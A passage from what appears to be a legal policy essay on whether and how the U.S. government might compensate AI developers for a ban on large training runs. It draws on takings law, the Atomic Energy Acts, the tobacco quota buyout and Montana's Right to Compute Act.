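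Musser recommends a claims process with arbitration, modeled on the pesticide law in *Monsanto*, which required companies to arbitrate before suing over their data. Specialists could value unusual equipment faster than a court, and judges might be less likely to question their figures. Under *Knick*, Congress can still require owners to use such a process before they sue. States have less freedom to require this, because owners can take claims against local governments directly to federal court.

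A clause denying all compensation would be a mistake because it would turn a dispute about money into one that threatened the ban itself. *Darby* suggests that the government is not liable for a taking when Congress has clearly excluded liability. A developer could then argue that it has no adequate way to get paid and that a court should block the ban.

Findings of harm matter mainly when the court decides whether there was a taking. They would have much less effect on the amount of compensation, although evidence of danger could lower it if buyers would have worried about lawsuits or accidents.

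### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress has previously combined strict control of a dangerous technology with compensation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning material such as plutonium that could fuel a bomb. It promised just compensation to anyone who already owned such material or lawfully produced it in privately financed research. The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and promised just compensation for those too.

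The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept compensation for revoked weapons patents and set up a board to advise on patent payments. In setting royalties, the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider how important an invention was and how much federal money had helped develop it. For other property the government took under certain sections, the commission set a price. An owner who thought it too low could accept 75 percent at once and sue for the rest. A similar rule for AI would give developers cash quickly without making them give up their claims to more.

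Mark and Scher treat the atomic energy laws as a model for classifying AI research, and the laws' compensation terms could be a model too. Those terms show that Congress can declare a technology too dangerous for private control and still pay the people who invested in it. They do not show that the Constitution requires payment for a training ban, because the government acquired the nuclear material and wanted the weapons inventions for itself. Payment was also cheap, since hardly anyone outside the government's program owned bomb material in 1946. In 1953, the commission paid $300,000 to use a neutron process that Enrico Fermi and several colleagues had patented, far less than a modern AI cluster costs.

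### Paying when the Constitution does not require it

The simplest reason to pay compensation is the fairness concern behind *Armstrong*. Payment could also make a ban easier to pass and enforce, because a developer that expected fair treatment would have less reason to hide a run, lobby against the law, or keep quiet about dangerous results from its own tests.

Congress has sometimes paid owners whose constitutional claims were doubtful. When it ended federal tobacco quotas in 2004, it provided about $10 billion for quota owners and growers and charged the cost to tobacco companies. Congress could likewise compensate the owners of idle training sites with a fee on sales of AI services that remained legal.

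The main economic objection is that a promise of payment encourages risky investment. Suppose a company can build a $10 billion site that will be worth $12 billion if training stays legal and $1.5 billion if Congress bans it, and the chance of a ban is 30 percent. Without compensation, the site's expected value is:

0.7 × $12 billion + 0.3 × $1.5 billion = $8.85 billion

The company would not build. If the government promised to refund the full cost after a ban, the expected value would rise to $11.4 billion and the company would build. The public would then be insuring investments in an activity it might need to stop.

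Critics of compensation can add that large AI companies spread risk more easily than most taxpayers, and that paying them might exhaust political support for other safety measures. A legislature worried about the cost of compensation might also delay a ban it believed necessary. Supporters usually answer that governments regulate carelessly when owners bear the cost. That argument is weaker here, because the harm from an uncontrolled AI system could fall on millions of people who have no say in a developer's decisions.

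Property-rights advocates think even a court award is often too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fair Market Value Compensation for Takings is Often Too Little* (2026) argues that paying market value often leaves owners with uncompensated losses, and Pacific Legal Foundation's *Pung v. Isabella County Brief for Petitioner* (2025) argues that an owner should be as well off as if the government had taken nothing. The complaint is most persuasive for a family home, which can be worth more to its owner than to any buyer, and less so for chips that a company bought as an investment.

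A limited program answers the incentive objection better than full compensation would. Congress could reimburse part of the documented cost of specialized sites and interrupted runs, but only for money companies had committed before a cutoff date earlier than the program's announcement, so that nobody could invest more in order to qualify. Companies might still expect similar payments after a future ban, so the program should pay less than the full loss.

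### State "right to compute" laws

Some legislators want to protect computing before anyone restricts it. Montana's governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* on April 16, 2025. The Act requires any state or local measure that restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, offers other states nearly the same text in its own *Right to Compute Act*.

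The test is far harder for a government to pass than the rational-basis test that would normally apply to a training cap under the Due Process Clause. Montana would have to show that less restrictive measures, such as secure testing, could not prevent the danger. The Act's examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data center buildings. Catastrophic risk from training is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The legislature also acknowledged in the Act's preamble that industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computing could threaten public safety.

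A state agency or county that capped training on its own would therefore face a serious challenge. The Montana legislature is less constrained, because it can repeal or override an ordinary statute. Montana voters could do the same by ballot initiative, which they used to ban cyanide mining. The Act ties the right to the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution to give it a firmer basis, but Montana's courts would ultimately decide what those clauses protect.

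The Act could not stop a federal ban. It covers only state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law. Stronger wording would not help, because under the Supremacy Clause valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, including state constitutions. A Montana developer might cite the Act in a federal takings case as evidence that state law treats the use of computers as a property right. This would add little, because the developer already owns its chips and the Act protects only lawful uses. Training above the federal cap would no longer be lawful.
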